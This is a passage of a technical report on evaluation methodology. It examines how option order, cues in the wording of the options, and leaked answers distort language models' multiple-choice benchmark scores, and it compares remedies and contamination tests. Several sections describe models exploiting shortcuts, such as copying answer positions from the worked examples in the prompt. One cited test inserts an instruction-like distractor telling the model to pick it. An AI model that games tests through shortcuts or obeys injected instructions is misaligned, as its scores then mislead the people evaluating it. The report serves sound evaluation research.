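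The last column of the table shows that Llama gave different answers to identical requests on 27 of 100 items with reasoning, against 10 with the direct prompt, even though all requests used temperature 0. This check and the flip rate both compare four responses per item, so a good part of the 53.3% could be ordinary variation between runs. Reasoning may have made Llama's answers less sensitive to order but also less repeatable, with the two effects roughly cancelling in the flip rate. Hanna and Feng note that some flips may come from the provider's servers rather than from order, but with only 100 repeated items we can't say how many.

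### How "all of the above" can look like position bias

An RStd computed with the options in a single order may reflect the items rather than the model. Recall at D is then measured only on items whose writers put the answer at D, and those may be harder. In Hanna and Feng's MMLU sample, for example, nearly all the correct answers of the "all of the above" kind are at D, as the previous section noted.

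Accuracy can differ by letter even when position has no influence, as one of Hanna and Feng's methods shows. The model sees the question with one option at a time and scores each option from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring option is taken as its answer. GPT-4.1 mini still got only 77.4% of the D items right, against 83.5 to 86.6% at the other letters, for an RStd of 3.20. Without the items whose correct answer refers to other options, its accuracy at D was 82.6%. The method fails on those items because the model can't judge an answer like "all of the above" without seeing the other options.

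Rotating the options solves this problem, since every item then contributes to recall at every letter. But it creates a smaller one, because a rotation can put "all of the above" at A, with nothing above it. If the model then changes its answer, that is hardly a fault in the model. In the MMLU sample, 78 items contain such an option, so they could account for up to 6.8 points of any flip rate in the table. Testers could avoid this by dropping these items or rewording the option as "all of these".

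Scoring options one at a time isn't a good general remedy either. It takes four requests per item and raised accuracy in only three of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. Models tend to give round-number scores, so ties are common. On 21% of the MMLU items, the correct option tied with another for Llama's top score. Depending on how ties are broken, Llama's accuracy could be from 47.0% to 68.3%.

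### Voting over rotations

A simpler remedy is to ask each item in every rotation and take the content chosen most often. On item 4 in the invented table, the correct option gets two votes and two distractors get one each, so the vote is right. On item 2, all four options get one vote, so the result depends on a tie-breaking rule. The answer to item 3 is still wrong. The flip rate of the voted answer is zero by definition, because the same set of rotations produces the same vote whichever order comes first.

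Voting multiplies the number of requests by four, and the gains in accuracy are small. With letter-only answers, Hanna and Feng found that voting raised MMLU accuracy by 0.3 points for GPT-4.1 mini, 1.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.9 for Qwen and 2.8 for Llama. Of the eight comparisons across MMLU and ARC-Challenge, only Llama's gain of 3.4 points on ARC-Challenge remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

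Voting helped more when the model reasoned first. It added 5.1 points for Llama, 3.5 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.2 for Qwen and nothing for GPT-4.1 mini, compared with a single reasoned answer on MMLU. These gains may have little to do with order. Llama, Qwen and Claude Haiku 4.5 were also the models whose reasoned answers varied most between identical requests, so a vote over four tries in one order might have helped them too. Hanna and Feng do not report results for such a vote.

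### Hiding the options or removing their letters

Testers can try to reduce the effect of option order and labels by asking for an answer before showing the options. In Hanna and Feng's two-stage method, the model first answers in its own words, then receives the options in a second request and picks the one that matches its answer. For GPT-4.1 mini on MMLU, this cut the flip rate from 20.3% to 12.6% with no clear change in accuracy. But on ARC-Challenge, accuracy fell by 7.3 points for Llama and 5.4 for Qwen, and both models' flip rates rose by about 6 points.

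They also replaced the second request with a program that compares the wording of the answer with each option. Order can't affect this program, so the flip rate fell to zero, but the test became a poor measure of what the models knew. Accuracy on MMLU fell to between 37% and 47% for all four models, because they wrote their answers without seeing the options and often used different words.

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, keep the options visible but remove the letters. Their method has four steps:

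1. Replace A, B, C and D with identical dashes, as in an unordered list.
2. Ask the model to write out the full text of its chosen option, after reasoning if it likes.
3. Extract the final answer from the response with text patterns, falling back on the last sentence.
4. Use a small embedding model, which turns text into vectors, to find the option closest in meaning.

The method needs one request per item and no access to probabilities, and Nowak and colleagues report that it adds 3% to computation. They tested it on 13 open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and five benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks have four or five options, but MMLU-Pro has up to ten. For each model, they compared accuracy in the original order with accuracy when the correct answer was placed in each position in turn. The variance of accuracy across these runs was, on average (geometric mean), 0.33 times the variance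 with letters, and they describe the loss of accuracy as minimal.

The ratio varied widely across benchmarks and models. On MMLU-Pro it was 0.99, which means no improvement. Llama-3.1-8B had an average ratio of 0.96 over the five benchmarks, and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano had 0.07. Many models also scored best on MMLU-Pro when the options were in their published order, with or without letters. Nowak and colleagues take this as a sign of position bias, but a model that had memorized the published items might show the same pattern.

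The method may be removing a cue that came from the worked examples in the prompt. Each prompt contained five, and on four of the five benchmarks Nowak and colleagues put the correct answers in those examples in the same position as the answer to the test item. A model could therefore learn from the examples that the answer is always, say, C. To show that models do this, they built NonsenseQA, 1,000 four-option items made of random words with a randomly chosen "correct" answer. Guessing would score about 25%. When the options were labelled with letters, some models scored above 95%, and no model averaged below 40%. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, referred to the examples' answers in its written reasoning. When dashes replaced the letters, several models scored close to 25%, though others stayed around 50%.

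Much of the threefold reduction may therefore come from blocking this shortcut, which a tester could also avoid by mixing up the answers in the examples. GPQA gives a cleaner estimate because its examples stayed fixed. The average ratio there was 0.49, and variance fell for nine of the 13 models, which is still a useful gain for little extra work.

Hanna and Feng tried something similar, but kept the letters visible and required models to give the full answer text. Flip rates on MMLU fell by 3.3 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 6.5 for Claude Haiku 4.5, without a clear change in accuracy. Qwen lost 15.1 points of accuracy, mostly because the matching program could not match 219 of its 1,140 answers to an option. Anyone who uses text matching should report how many answers the program failed to match.

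Replacing the option letters with other symbols can itself lower a model's accuracy. According to Nowak and colleagues, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the letters with emoji and found that accuracy fell more than when they shuffled the options. In their own trials, Nowak and colleagues got steadier scores with identical labels than with distinct ones.

### Correcting the probabilities

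A tester who can read the probability of each answer letter can use two corrections that take less computation. Ok and colleagues compared them on open models and found that they fix different problems.

PriDe, a method from Zheng and colleagues, estimates how much a model favors each letter. The tester runs a small share of the items with the options in every rotation and averages each letter's probability to cancel out the effect of the content. On the remaining items, the tester divides each letter's probability by this estimate. If the estimate is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each of the others, and the model gives A 0.40, B 0.35, C 0.15 and D 0.10 on a new item, dividing gives 1.0, 1.75, 0.75 and 0.5, so the answer changes from A to B.

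The reversal product multiplies the probability a model gives each option in the original order by the probability it gives that option when the order is reversed. Reversal moves an option at A to D, so a steady preference for early letters cancels. A preference for A and D over B and C remains, because reversal only swaps A with D and B with C.

The table averages results over the benchmarks with four or ten options. Answers were read from the letter probabilities. "Range" is the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy as the letter changes, when all the correct options are placed at the same letter. "Rank swaps" is the share of model pairs whose order on a benchmark changes between rotations of the options.

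| Method | Range (points) | Rank swaps | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in items always wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 15.4% | | |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Reversal product | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe and the reversal product both lowered RStd from 6.4 to 3.6 points, but the reversal product also removed about a third of the flips, while PriDe left the flip rate almost unchanged. A tester who looked only at RStd would miss this difference.

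To separate the effects without an answer key, Ok and colleagues count how often a model picks each letter over all items and rotations. An item that doesn't flip lands once on every letter and contributes an even share. The unevenness of the total is therefore

$$\text{SD of letter shares} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{positional skew},$$

where the positional skew is the same standard deviation for the flipping items alone. In the invented table, the model picked A nine times out of 16, B three times, and C and D twice each. The standard deviation of these shares is 0.18, which is a flip rate of 0.5 times a skew of 0.36. PriDe mainly lowers the skew, and the reversal product mainly lowers the flip rate.

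The last column of the remedies table shows that a stable answer can still be wrong. When the reversal product stopped an item from flipping, the model settled on a wrong option about two times in five. In nine out of ten of those cases, the wrong option was already the model's most frequent choice. Any claim that a method reduces flips should be reported with the method's accuracy.

### Penalizing inconsistency in the score

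Cavalin and colleagues leave the model's answers alone and change the score. Their altered versions of each item, described in the previous section, number $2 + 6(k-1)$ for $k$ options, so a four-option item needs 20 requests. If $s$ is accuracy on the original items and $s_{\text{all}}$ is the share of items the model gets right in every version, the adjusted score is

$$s \times \bigl[1 - (s - s_{\text{all}})\bigr].$$

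On the five-option medical items from the previous section, BioMedical Llama3's 73% and 31% give $0.73 \times 0.58 \approx 0.42$.

The adjustment can change how models rank. On the 1,172 ARC-Challenge items, Llama-3.1-8B scored 72% and DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model scored 64%, but Llama was right in every version of only 7% of items, compared with 23% for DeepSeek. The adjusted scores are 0.25 for Llama and 0.38 for DeepSeek. Part of such a gap may come from formatting, because the program reads only the first token of each response. If even one answer in 20 starts with the wrong word, the item counts as inconsistent.

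The formula also penalises weak models less for inconsistency. BioMistral answered 38% of the medical items correctly, but only 11% correctly in every version. It kept 29% of its original score under the strict rule, while BioMedical Llama3 kept 42%. Yet the term in square brackets is 0.73 for BioMistral and 0.58 for BioMedical Llama3, which makes BioMistral look more consistent. For a model with no right answers, the term would be a perfect 1. Reporting $s$ and $s_{\text{all}}$ separately seems more informative than combining them into one number.

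### Do order effects change rankings?

In Ok and colleagues' data, rotating the options made 15.4% of model pairs swap places on a benchmark, before any correction. Many of those pairs probably had similar scores to begin with, since a small shift in accuracy is enough to reverse a small lead. A model's accuracy can't differ between any two rotations by more than its flip rate, the share of items that flip.

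The effect averages out more when the changed answers don't favour a particular position. With reasoning, Llama changed its answer on half of the MMLU items, but its recall was almost the same whichever letter was correct, so its overall score would hardly depend on where the correct answers were placed. A model that strongly favours one position gains or loses on every test whose correct answers are unevenly spread across positions, and adding items doesn't remove that error.

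The choice of prompt can matter more than the order of the options. In Hanna and Feng's results, Claude Haiku 4.5 led GPT-4.1 mini by 2.6 points on MMLU with the direct prompt but trailed it by 2.4 points with the reasoning prompt.

When a tester compares one model before and after a disturbance, individual answer flips matter even if they have no consistent direction. Reshuffling the options between the two runs could change GPT-4.1 mini's answers on up to a fifth of the MMLU items, even if the model itself hasn't changed. The order should stay fixed across the two runs, or both runs should cover every rotation of the options.

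### Do stronger models flip less?

Ok and colleagues tested 41 open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 12 benchmarks, though not every model was tested on every benchmark. The benchmarks had 219 to 10,042 items, with two, four or ten options per item, so chance accuracy was 50%, 25% or 10%. The rank correlation between accuracy and flip rate was −0.95, so the more accurate a model was on a benchmark, the less it tended to flip there. Positional skew correlated much more weakly with accuracy, at −0.33.

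Part of the link with the flip rate is arithmetic. Every flipping item produces at least one wrong answer among its $k$ rotations, so with average accuracy $A$ over all rotations,

$$\text{flip rate} \le k(1-A).$$

A model with 96% accuracy on four-option items can flip on at most 16% of them. But this limit doesn't fully explain the correlation, which was still −0.88 on four-option benchmarks where accuracy was 75% or lower and the formula imposes no limit. Flips were also concentrated on items where the model's top two options had similar probabilities, much as Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had suggested. This held even among items the model got wrong in every order.

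Testing only four rotations also misses some flips. In a smaller group of eight models tested on all 24 orders of the four options, the average flip rate was 47%, compared with 38% on the four rotations alone.

Evidence on current commercial models is thin. Ok and colleagues tested gpt-6.1-sol, gpt-6-luna and gpt-5.6-terra on 535 four-option items from five MMLU subjects, with one-letter replies. The flip rates were 3.6%, 34.2% and 11.6% respectively. Because these models can answer the same prompt differently, the researchers also repeated one order and compared pairs of responses. For gpt-6.1-sol, answers differed on 1.7% of items when the order stayed the same and 1.6% when it changed; for gpt-5.6-terra, the figures were 6.2% and 6.7%. Only gpt-6-luna was clearly more likely to change its answer after reordering, with figures of 16.8% and 21.0%. Using a deliberately cautious test, the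 researchers found no preference for any position in any of the three models.

For two of these three models, reordering adds little or nothing to the variation that occurs without it. The high flip rate of gpt-6-luna shows that a recent model can still be unstable, though most of its instability also appears without reordering. None of the four studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon, the highest scorers on GPQA Diamond in the previous section. If Astra's 96.0% held over all four rotations, by the formula it could flip on at most 32 of the 198 items, but the actual number is unknown.

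## Can a model find the right option without seeing the question?

Rotating the options can't expose a model that relies on clues in their wording, such as length. To look for such clues, testers delete the question, show the model only the options and ask it to pick one. The model's score, called its choices-only accuracy, would stay near chance if the options held no information about the answer, but it is often far higher.

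### An item that gives itself away

Suppose a test-taker sees only these options:

- A. The flour melts.
- B. The salt swells.
- C. Yeast feeds on sugars and gives off carbon dioxide, which collects in bubbles in the dough.
- D. The water freezes.

The hidden question is "Why does bread dough rise?", and most people could guess C without seeing it. C has 16 words and the others have three each. Writers often add detail until the correct answer is strictly true, and write the distractors less carefully. C is also the most specific option, since it names a substance and where it ends up, and it stands out as the only one that describes a living thing.

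These clues are hard to remove. Cutting C to "The yeast ferments" removes the extra length and detail, but anyone who knows that flour doesn't melt and that water doesn't freeze in a warm kitchen can still find the answer. The writer could instead ask which gas makes dough rise and offer carbon dioxide, oxygen, nitrogen and hydrogen, but then carbon dioxide is the only option that isn't an element. Methane, ammonia and sulfur dioxide would be better distractors, though a test-taker might still guess carbon dioxide because it is the answer to so many school science questions.

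Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, found equally plain clues in MMLU-Pro. In a chemistry item about a change in entropy, nine options have the unit J/K and the correct one is 0 with no unit. In a biology item, the correct option lists six parts of a cell, while each of the nine distractors lists three.

### What the score bounds

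Suppose a model scores 80% when it sees the question and 45% when it sees only the answer choices. At most 45% of the items can be right both ways, so the model gets at least 35% right only when it sees the question. In general, if $s$ is the ordinary score and $s_o$ the choices-only score, the share of items that the model gets right only with the question is at least $s - s_o$.

The test can't show how many of the 45% the model would have solved without relying on clues if it had seen the question. A model that knows why dough rises doesn't need the clues in option C. A low score also doesn't show that an item set is free of clues, because another model may find some that this one missed.

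For a robustness test, choices-only accuracy is often a better floor than the chance level. A model that drops from 80% to 45% under a disturbance may have lost all its knowledge of the subject and still be picking options by their appearance. The same problem comes up again with the biology items of WMDP. The tester should measure the floor on the disturbed model too, since the disturbance may have damaged its ability to use clues in the options.

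### A classifier trained on options alone

To measure how much the options reveal about the answer, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. Where a benchmark came with training items, they used those. Otherwise they trained on a random half of the test items and scored the model on the other half.

The table adds the correction for guessing described earlier in the report. For MMLU-Pro, it uses a chance level of 10%, as Chandak and colleagues do, although some items have fewer than ten options. SuperGPQA has graduate-level questions that experts wrote with help from language models, and MMMU-Pro has questions about images. HellaSwag asks for the most likely ending to a short passage, and GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions.

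| Benchmark | Chance level | Accuracy from options alone | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro, without the images | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50% | 83% | 66% |

These gaps are too wide to be chance. Even half of MMLU-Pro is about 6,000 items, which gives a standard error below one point. The MMMU-Pro result is less certain because Chandak and colleagues pooled its standard subset with one that presents questions inside images. If an item appears in both subsets, a random split can put one copy in the training half and the other in the test half, and the classifier could have memorized the answer.

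More options did not make MMLU-Pro harder to answer without the question. Its chance level is less than half of MMLU's, yet the classifier scored slightly higher on it. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra distractors, so the classifier may have learned partly to tell one writer's style from another's. That can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier also reached 61% on a replica of MMLU for which a language model wrote the questions and all the options. Models apparently write correct answers differently from incorrect ones.

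### Why training changes what the test measures

Given only the options, the same Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro without training and 41% after training. The difference comes from what it learned about this particular benchmark, such as which of the question writers' habits go with correct answers. A prompted model can use only its knowledge of the world and of tests in general.

A trained classifier's accuracy therefore measures how much the item set's options reveal about the answers. It is a lower bound on the best accuracy any program could reach from the options alone, because a better classifier might find more clues. A prompted model's score measures how well that model uses the options without being trained on the benchmark's patterns. Someone repairing a benchmark needs the classifier's accuracy, while someone who wants to know what a particular model could score without the question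 needs the prompted score.

GoldenSwag was designed to correct faults in HellaSwag. Without the question, prompted models score lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained classifier scored higher. The corrections seem to have removed clues that prompted models use while leaving, or even strengthening, those that a classifier can learn.

The clues can also be simple enough for a much smaller model to use. DeBERTa, an older text classifier with about 500 million parameters, did about as well as Qwen3-4B on MMLU, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA. It learned nothing on the two ten-option text benchmarks.

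### What reasoning models do without the question

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 prompted models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, on 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. Each model answered with and without seeing the question, and with and without writing out its reasoning first. The prompt allowed "any strategy necessary".

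All 12 models scored well above chance (about 25% on both benchmarks) without the question, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. The table shows choices-only accuracy for six of the models.

| Model | ARC, direct | ARC, reasoning | MMLU, direct | MMLU, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3% | 48.4% | 41.7% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% | 53.5% | 46.5% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4% | 52.9% | 42.6% | 49.2% |
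| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3% | 44.4% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| Command R | 45.3% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 40.4% |

Reasoning helped less without the question than with it. It significantly improved accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark without the question, and in 25 with it (27 according to the paper's introduction). When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet, the models' reasoning traces got longer, but their choices-only accuracy did not rise significantly.

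On SuperGPQA, three models (GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R) scored about the same with and without the question when they answered directly, so their scores with the question could have come entirely from the options. When they reasoned before answering, the question made a clear difference to their scores.

One researcher then sorted 180 choices-only reasoning traces on ARC, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B, by the strategy the model used. A second researcher independently labelled 20 of them, with 93% agreement. In some traces, the model relied on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, it recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, looked for a pattern or guessed the missing question.

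In one trace, the model is given only the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium. Trees are the only renewable resource and aluminium is the only metal, so either could be the answer. The model picks trees because "Which of the following is a renewable resource?" seems a more likely school question than one about metals.

A written trace need not describe how the model really chose. Balepur and colleagues therefore ran three checks:

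1. Models kept their direct answers after reasoning far more often than chance would predict.
2. GPT-5 could tell which option a model had picked from its trace more than 90% of the time.
3. The researchers altered the options of 42 items, for example by duplicating the correct one or making it false. The models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration.

The second check is weak, since a trace usually names the option it is heading for. The researchers themselves call the traces soft evidence.

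### Shortcut or inference?

Chandak and colleagues warn that if a model can pick the right options without seeing the questions, the benchmark may not measure the ability to answer questions. Balepur and colleagues reply that a model which works out the missing question and then answers it is using knowledge the item was meant to test, much as a student with partial knowledge does.

The paper's best evidence compares the guessed questions with the real ones. On ARC, the guessed question matched the original 83% of the time when the model picked the right option and 9% of the time when it picked a wrong one. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

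But the same pattern would appear if the model chose first and invented the question afterwards. If it picked trees because they look different, it would probably then write a question about renewable resources, which matches the real one, while picking aluminium would lead to a question about metals, which doesn't. To separate the two explanations, a tester could assign the model an option at random and ask it to write a question to fit. If the match rate were again about 83% when the assigned option happened to be correct, the rate in the study would be weak evidence of how the model made its choice.

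Other evidence points to shortcuts, at least on some items. A classifier like DeBERTa writes no reasoning and probably can't reconstruct a question, yet it does well on several benchmarks. That proves the surface clues exist, but not that prompted models use them. The trace study also tested for shortcuts directly by changing an option in one item. The question was what could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle, which was wrong.

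But shallow cues don't seem to account for most of the success. On ARC, the regression in the trace study implies that a trace with a shallow cue had about half the odds of being right as one without. On MMLU, no strategy clearly predicted success or failure.

Both happen, so the right response depends on how the score is used. A model that infers the question about trees does know that trees are renewable, which has some value in a test of knowledge. The distinction matters less in a robustness test, because either strategy can produce a right answer when the model has ignored the question.

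A tester can avoid the dispute by writing several questions for the same options. Aluminium is the correct answer to "Which of these is a metal?", and two more questions could make oil and coal correct. If each of the four options is correct once, a model that sees only the options and always picks the same one scores exactly 25% over the four items, whatever its reasoning. However, good sets of four questions are hard to write.

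### Auditing whole benchmarks with BenchMarker

BenchMarker, the toolkit from Balepur and colleagues mentioned in the first section, distinguishes shortcuts from inference. Its shortcut check has GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet answer each item from the options alone and guess the missing question. BenchMarker reports a shortcut only if the models find the right option by majority vote and the guessed question doesn't match the real one.

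It also searches the web for copies of the items (a sign of contamination, which the next section covers) and checks each item against 19 writing rules from education research. The rules require, for example, a clearly stated problem, a single correct option, plausible distractors, and options that fit the question grammatically.

The researchers tested the automatic judges against 8,042 human labels. On shortcuts, GPT-5 agreed with the human label for 82% of 271 items, while a program that always answered "no flaw" would have agreed for 64%. On the writing rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with 82% of 3,419 labels, compared with 74% for the same baseline. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61 for shortcuts and 0.53 for the writing rules. Gemini's kappa fell to 0.33 on 4,123 existing labels for university exam questions. BenchMarker's counts are therefore better for comparing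 benchmarks than for deciding whether a single item is flawed. The shortcut labels also record only whether the question a model guessed matches the real one, so a model that used a shortcut and made up a matching question afterward can appear to have inferred the question.

The audit covered up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. The shortcut filter made the biggest difference on TruthfulQA, where models found the right option without the question on 83% of items but only 6% counted as shortcuts. SocialIQA, a test of social common sense, had the highest shortcut rate, at 23%.

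Writing errors were far more common. Educators consider an item unacceptable if it breaks two or more of the rules. In the four benchmarks drawn from student exams, 25 to 64% of items did so, compared with 77 to 100% in the other eight. In those eight, the most common faults were failing to state the problem in the question (61% of items), implausible distractors (56%) and unclear language (54%). Some of these faults reflect the format more than careless writing. Every HellaSwag item broke at least two rules, but the task is to choose how a passage continues, so the items never state a problem.

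Ten models averaged 75% on items with two or more writing errors and 83% on the rest. Accuracy was lower on the items with more errors in all 11 benchmarks that had both groups, though some benchmarks had very few items with fewer than two errors. Overall, the models averaged 77% both on items with shortcuts and on items without them. Strong models may already know the answers that a shortcut would give them.

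Removing the items with shortcuts did not change the ranking of the ten models, but removing the items with two or more writing errors moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. These changes in rank were larger than random subsets of the same size would produce, but the models' scores were close. On the items that remained, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.1% and GPT-5 scored 95.8%.

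Repairs can introduce new faults. By BenchMarker's count, the share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, and the share with a distractor that is also correct rose from 10% to 22%. In one MMLU-Pro item about how an element's atomic number changes, the options include both "zero" (the marked answer) and "does not change". When GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Qwen 235B rewrote faulty TruthfulQA items, more than half of the rewritten items had a new error.

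BenchMarker found shortcuts in 12% of items in both MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Yet the trained classifier scored much higher on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, 34% against 19% after correction for guessing. BenchMarker probably missed this difference because it uses prompted models, which miss patterns that only show up across thousands of items.

### Scoring how far an answer depends on the question

Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder Than Questions*, change the scoring but not the items. They first measure how often the options influence a model's answer more than the question does. For each item, they take the model's top two options and split the first option's lead over the second into the lead it has when the question is blank and the lead the question adds. If the blank-question lead is larger, they count the answer as choice-sensitive.

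In tests of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, where chance accuracy is about 25%, many answers were choice-sensitive, meaning that the options influenced them more than the question did. This was true of about 20 to 40% of answers when the prompt listed the options, and 50 to 60% when the model scored each option's wording without the list in the prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU, scored by letter, 24% of answers were choice-sensitive, and 60% of those were right, compared with 70% of the answers where the question dominated. Choice-sensitive answers are therefore often correct, which fits both readings of choices-only success.

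Their proposed score, the Normalized Probability Shift by the Question (NPSQ), rewards an option for gaining probability when the question appears. With $Q$ for the question, $C$ for the list of options and $x$ for one option,

$$\text{NPSQ}(x) = \frac{\log P(x \mid Q, C) - \log P(x \mid C)}{-\log P(x \mid C)}.$$

The score is 0 if the question makes no difference and 1 if it makes the option certain. The tester takes the option with the highest score as the model's answer. In this invented example, the ordinary rule picks A and NPSQ picks B:

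| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without the question | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Probability with the question | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| NPSQ | −0.56 | 0.43 | 0 | −0.30 |

To test the score, Cho and colleagues replaced one distractor in each item with irrelevant text. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored HellaSwag endings by likelihood, it chose the inserted text "Hello, everyone." for 93% of its answers, and its accuracy fell by 54 points. Under NPSQ, it chose that text for fewer than 0.2% of answers. NPSQ gave weaker protection on MMLU when the options had letters and the inserted text was an instruction to choose that option. The model chose it for 27% of answers under the ordinary rule and 10% under NPSQ.

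NPSQ can also penalize a model for favoring the correct option before it sees the question. Suppose that a model first gives option C of the bread item, the correct one, a probability of 0.90 and splits the rest evenly. After seeing the question, it gives C 0.88, A 0.06 and the other two 0.03 each. The NPSQ is −0.21 for C and 0.17 for A, so the tester would record the model's answer as A, that dough rises because the flour melts. NPSQ seems more useful alongside accuracy than in place of it. It also requires the probability of each option, so a tester can't use it on a model whose provider releases only text, whereas a choices-only run works on any model that will answer.

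## What happens when the answers have leaked?

A model doesn't need clues in the options if it already has the answer. The answer can reach it by three routes. The test items may be in its training data, which is contamination in the usual sense. A model with a search tool may find an item and its answer on the web during the test. Or the prompt may give the answer away, as the worked examples in Nowak and colleagues' prompts did by showing the position of the correct option. (A partly written chain of thought can also contain an answer, as a later section describes.)

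Any of these routes can hide damage to a model. Suppose that a share $\lambda$ of the items has leaked, that the model always gets those right, and that a disturbance lowers its accuracy on the rest from $s$ to $s'$. The measured drop is then

$$(1-\lambda)(s-s').$$

Suppose 30% of the items have leaked and the model always answers those correctly. If its accuracy on the other items falls from 60% to 40%, its overall score falls from 72% to 58%. The overall score drops by only 14 points, although accuracy on the unleaked items dropped by 20.

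Contamination also distorts comparisons between disturbances, because the effect of each one depends on what the model memorized. For the item about the air we breathe, it could have memorized the letter B or the word "nitrogen". The table shows the results we would expect from three hypothetical models.

| What the model relies on | Options reordered | Question reworded | "None of the others" replaces nitrogen at B |
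|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the letter B | Wrong | May be wrong | Right |
| Memory of the word "nitrogen" | Right | May be wrong | Probably wrong |
| Knowledge of what air contains | Right | Right | Right, if it trusts its knowledge |

A model that remembers the wording of the answers will have a low flip rate, so stability under reordering is no evidence against contamination.

Counting how many items appear online is also inconclusive. Balepur and colleagues used BenchMarker and found 45% of their MMLU sample on the web, while *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) found 13.8% of 513 MMLU items using another search engine and a different rule for counting matches. An item on the web may also have had no effect on the model. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found contamination of 1 to 47% across six multiple-choice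 benchmarks. Contamination generally came with significantly higher accuracy on ARC and HellaSwag, but made little difference on MMLU. Testers therefore look for signs of memorization in the model's output.

### Asking for a hidden wrong option

A multiple-choice item contains text that nobody could derive from knowledge of the subject, namely the exact wording of its distractors. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, used this to test for memorized items:

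1. Remove items with options that are easy to guess, such as yes/no pairs and mathematical symbols, and items in which two options have very similar wording.
2. Hide one distractor.
3. Show the model the question, the correct answer and the other distractors, and ask for the missing text.
4. Count how often the reply matches the hidden distractor exactly.

Random text would almost never match the hidden option. On MMLU, ChatGPT reproduced that option 52% of the time and GPT-4 57%, compared with 0% for Llama 2-13B and 1% for Mistral-7B. On TruthfulQA, none of the four models exceeded 15%. When the researchers then trained ChatGPT on the MMLU test items, its rate rose to nearly 100%, so the method detects heavy contamination.

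An informed guess at a hidden option succeeds more often than random text. One item asks which option is not a nonstate actor threatening the United States. The correct answer is China. ChatGPT supplied the hidden wrong option, "Drug traffickers", but a person who had never seen the item might also suggest it. A fair baseline would come from similar items that the model can't have seen. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) makes this comparison for three models, which guessed hidden options much less often on newly generated items about machine learning and finance than on existing benchmarks in those fields. That fits contamination of the older items, although the new distractors may be harder to guess.

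A low rate doesn't show that a model hasn't seen the answers, either. Deng and colleagues note that most of the other open models they tested gave the correct answer instead of attempting the task, regardless of how the instruction was phrased.

Reddy and Karmakar ran the method on six newer models and 513 MMLU items. Exact matches ranged from 0% for DeepSeek-R1 to 21% for Qwen3-235B and averaged 14%. They also report signs of memorization in 72.5% of items. This figure is much higher because it includes replies that share half their words with the hidden option and cases where the model fills in one missing word of the question. A reader can often guess a missing word from context, so without a run on unseen items, we can't tell how much of the 72.5% is memorization.

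DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on ordinary MMLU items in this study, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It never matched a hidden option or word exactly, yet it had the highest rate of partial matches. A scoring program that misread the model's long responses seems a more likely explanation than the special kind of memory the paper proposes.

### Checking for a preference for the published order

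A benchmark file lists its items in some order, usually an arbitrary one. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to find this order more probable than another, while a model trained on the file might. Oren and colleagues turned this into a test in 2023. In its simplest form, the tester joins the items in the published order and computes the probability that the model gives the whole text, then does the same for many shuffled versions. If $r$ of $m$ shuffled versions are at least as probable as the published one, the p-value is

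$$p = \frac{r+1}{m+1}.$$

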